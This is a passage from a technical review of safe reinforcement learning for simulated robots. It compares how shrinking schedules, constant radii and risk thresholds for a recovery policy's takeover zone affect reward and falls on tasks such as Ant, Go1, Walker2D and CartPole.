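For the first 22% of training, Ant's zone was at least as large as the zone with which it fell only 4 times. The recovery policy could take over early, and the task policy, which imitates successful recoveries, probably had many good examples to copy. By the time takeovers came as late as 5 cm before a fall, the task policy had learned to balance and seldom needed help. With a constant small zone, an untrained policy faces such late takeovers from the first step. Daneshmand and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that removing imitation ruins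 training on Ant even with the schedule.

They also compared four schedules on Ant. These runs used a d_max of 0.56 instead of 0.4, so the figures differ slightly from those above.

| Schedule on Ant | Reward | Falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 2,938 | 1,058 |
| Logarithmic | 3,055 | 1,120 |
| Four sudden jumps | 1,601 | 5,796 |
| Constant at the maximum | 305 | 30,305 |

The linear and logarithmic schedules performed about equally well. The robot fell more than five times as often with a schedule of four sudden jumps as with the linear schedule, perhaps because each jump exposed the task policy to many unfamiliar states at once.

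The constant setting in this comparison is a weak baseline because an upright Ant reaches the fall height at a distance of 0.45, so at a radius of 0.56 the recovery policy does not respond to a collapse at all. PPO without recovery had about the same results in the same batch of runs (a reward of 289 and 33,984 falls). The constant radii in the main sweep are a fairer comparison, and the schedule beats them on Ant too.

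Shrinking the zone more slowly does not always make training safer. When Daneshmand and colleagues doubled the training time on Ant and stretched the shrinking schedule to match, the reward barely changed but the average number of falls rose from 1,058 to 4,227. The robot had twice as many steps in which to fall, but that alone would not explain a fourfold increase. The number of falls also varied widely between runs.

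### Why a constant radius can match the schedule on Go1

On Go1, the constant 50% radius gave almost the same reward as the schedule (5,409 against 5,509) with fewer than half the falls (390 against 830). The 75% radius matched the schedule in both reward and falls.

One likely reason is that Go1 can learn to walk with a constant zone of the right size. At 50%, the zone leaves enough room for a useful gait, and the recovery policy can reliably handle most takeovers. Ant had no such setting. A zone large enough to keep it upright also kept it from running, and with a smaller zone it fell before it learned to balance.

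The schedule also spends little time near Go1's best radius. It starts at 0.05, passes 0.075 after a sixth of training and ends at about 0.20, which is larger than any constant radius in the sweep. For most of training, the zone is therefore smaller than the one that led to the fewest falls.

Daneshmand and colleagues conclude that the schedule's advantage on Go1 is that a designer does not have to search for the right constant radius. The designer still has to choose d_max, where the schedule ends. The researchers set it by checking that takeovers became rare during normal operation, and they acknowledge that they did not vary it systematically with the schedule in place.

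Comparing separate batches of runs gives a rough idea of how much the choice of d_max matters. On Ant, raising it from 0.4 to 0.56 made little difference. On HalfCheetah, raising it from 2.0 to 3.2 increased falls from 15 to 164. With the larger value, the radius passed 1.65, beyond which no takeover is possible, about halfway through training instead of four-fifths of the way through. On Go1, a d_max of 2.2 was so large that the recovery policy almost never acted, and SafeExplorer reduced falls compared with PPO by a factor of 1.6 instead of 21.

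On Walker2D, where a distance of 1 means a fall, the researchers tested schedules that ended at 0.25, 0.45 and 0.85. The walker fell 9,634, 17,722 and 29,984 times respectively, so the schedule ending at 0.25, which gave the largest zone, was the safest. It also earned the highest reward, 636 compared with 333 and 283. But the walker had come to depend on the recovery policy, and its task policy earned only 260 when acting alone. The researchers did not test a larger zone, so Walker2D might still show the same reversal as Go1.

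Changing the size of the zone did not fix a method that handled the recovery steps badly. Daneshmand and colleagues also varied d_max for their PPO version of Recovery RL's relabelling. On Ant, the best setting they found for any of the relabelling methods still led to 15,628 falls and a reward of 103. On Go1, average falls rose from 1,566 to 2,963 as d_max increased from 0.05 to 0.2, but individual runs differed so much that the trend is uncertain.

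### Varying the threshold of a learned zone

With a learned critic, a designer changes the size of the zone by moving the risk threshold ε. Thananjeyan and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on Recovery RL's block-lifting task, Object Extraction, with model-based recovery and a fixed discount factor. Averaged over ten runs, the final number of violations stayed relatively low across the range, and the number of successes held up. Methods that train a single policy with a penalty for risk were more sensitive to the size of the penalty.

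Part of this stability comes from discounting, which makes the warning time depend on the logarithm of the threshold ε. With this task's γ of 0.85, halving ε makes the recovery policy take over only about four steps earlier when a violation is certain. The critic rarely missed a danger completely on this task, so the experiment cannot show how the system would perform when that happens.

Shithil and Liu changed SEVI's risk and uncertainty thresholds by 20% in either direction. The success rate changed by less than 8% on Block Plucking, 9% on Transport Nut and 5% on USB insertion, even though the new thresholds changed the zone noticeably. In the USB task, raising the risk threshold from 0.65 to 0.78 would shorten the warning before an inevitable violation from 43 steps to 25, and lowering it to 0.52 would lengthen the warning to 65 steps.

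But the success rate is a poor measure of the zone's safety. When Shithil and Liu removed the uncertainty rule on Block Plucking, success fell only from 81% to 77%, but unsafe events during training rose by half. A 20% change in the thresholds could likewise have caused many more unsafe events with little effect on success.

The Go1 results show the same pattern with a hand-set zone. Between the 50% and 100% radii, falls varied almost fourfold while reward varied by less than 8%, so a designer who looked only at reward would have concluded that the radius hardly mattered. A designer who tested no radius below 50% would also have missed the sharp drop in reward at 25%.

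More generally, testing small changes around a tuned value reveals little about the effect of large errors, because tuning is meant to find a setting where performance is near its peak, and performance usually changes slowly close to a peak. Only a wider sweep can show how far that flat region extends.

Changing the threshold is also a poor way to simulate a faulty critic. Raising the threshold by 20% has the same effect as scaling all of the critic's scores to 83% of their usual values, but real critics make larger and more local errors, such as the missed collisions on Recovery RL's physical robot.

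SEVI's comparison of takeover rules shows that where the zone changes matters as well as how much it changes. Shithil and Liu compared the combined rule with rules based only on risk or only on uncertainty. For the same critic and thresholds, the combined rule gives the largest zone. Across the three tasks, it led to 24% fewer unsafe events than the risk rule and 31% fewer than the uncertainty rule, and it gave the best balance of safety and success. The larger zone helped because it covered actions that a single rule would have missed. On Go1, by contrast, enlarging the zone in every direction probably added many takeovers during ordinary walking.

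The margin experiments by Cao and colleagues, whose returns appear in the previous section, cover a much wider range but, like SafeExplorer's sweep, leave out critic errors. The researchers report the expected trade-off, in which a larger margin makes the recovery policy act earlier and a smaller one allows more exploration but leads to more violations.

With hard takeovers on CartPole, the return rose at each step up to a margin of 0.75, then fell by 29% at a margin of 1, where the task policy never acts. The sweep included no margins between 0.75 and 1, so it does not show how much larger the zone could have become before the return fell.
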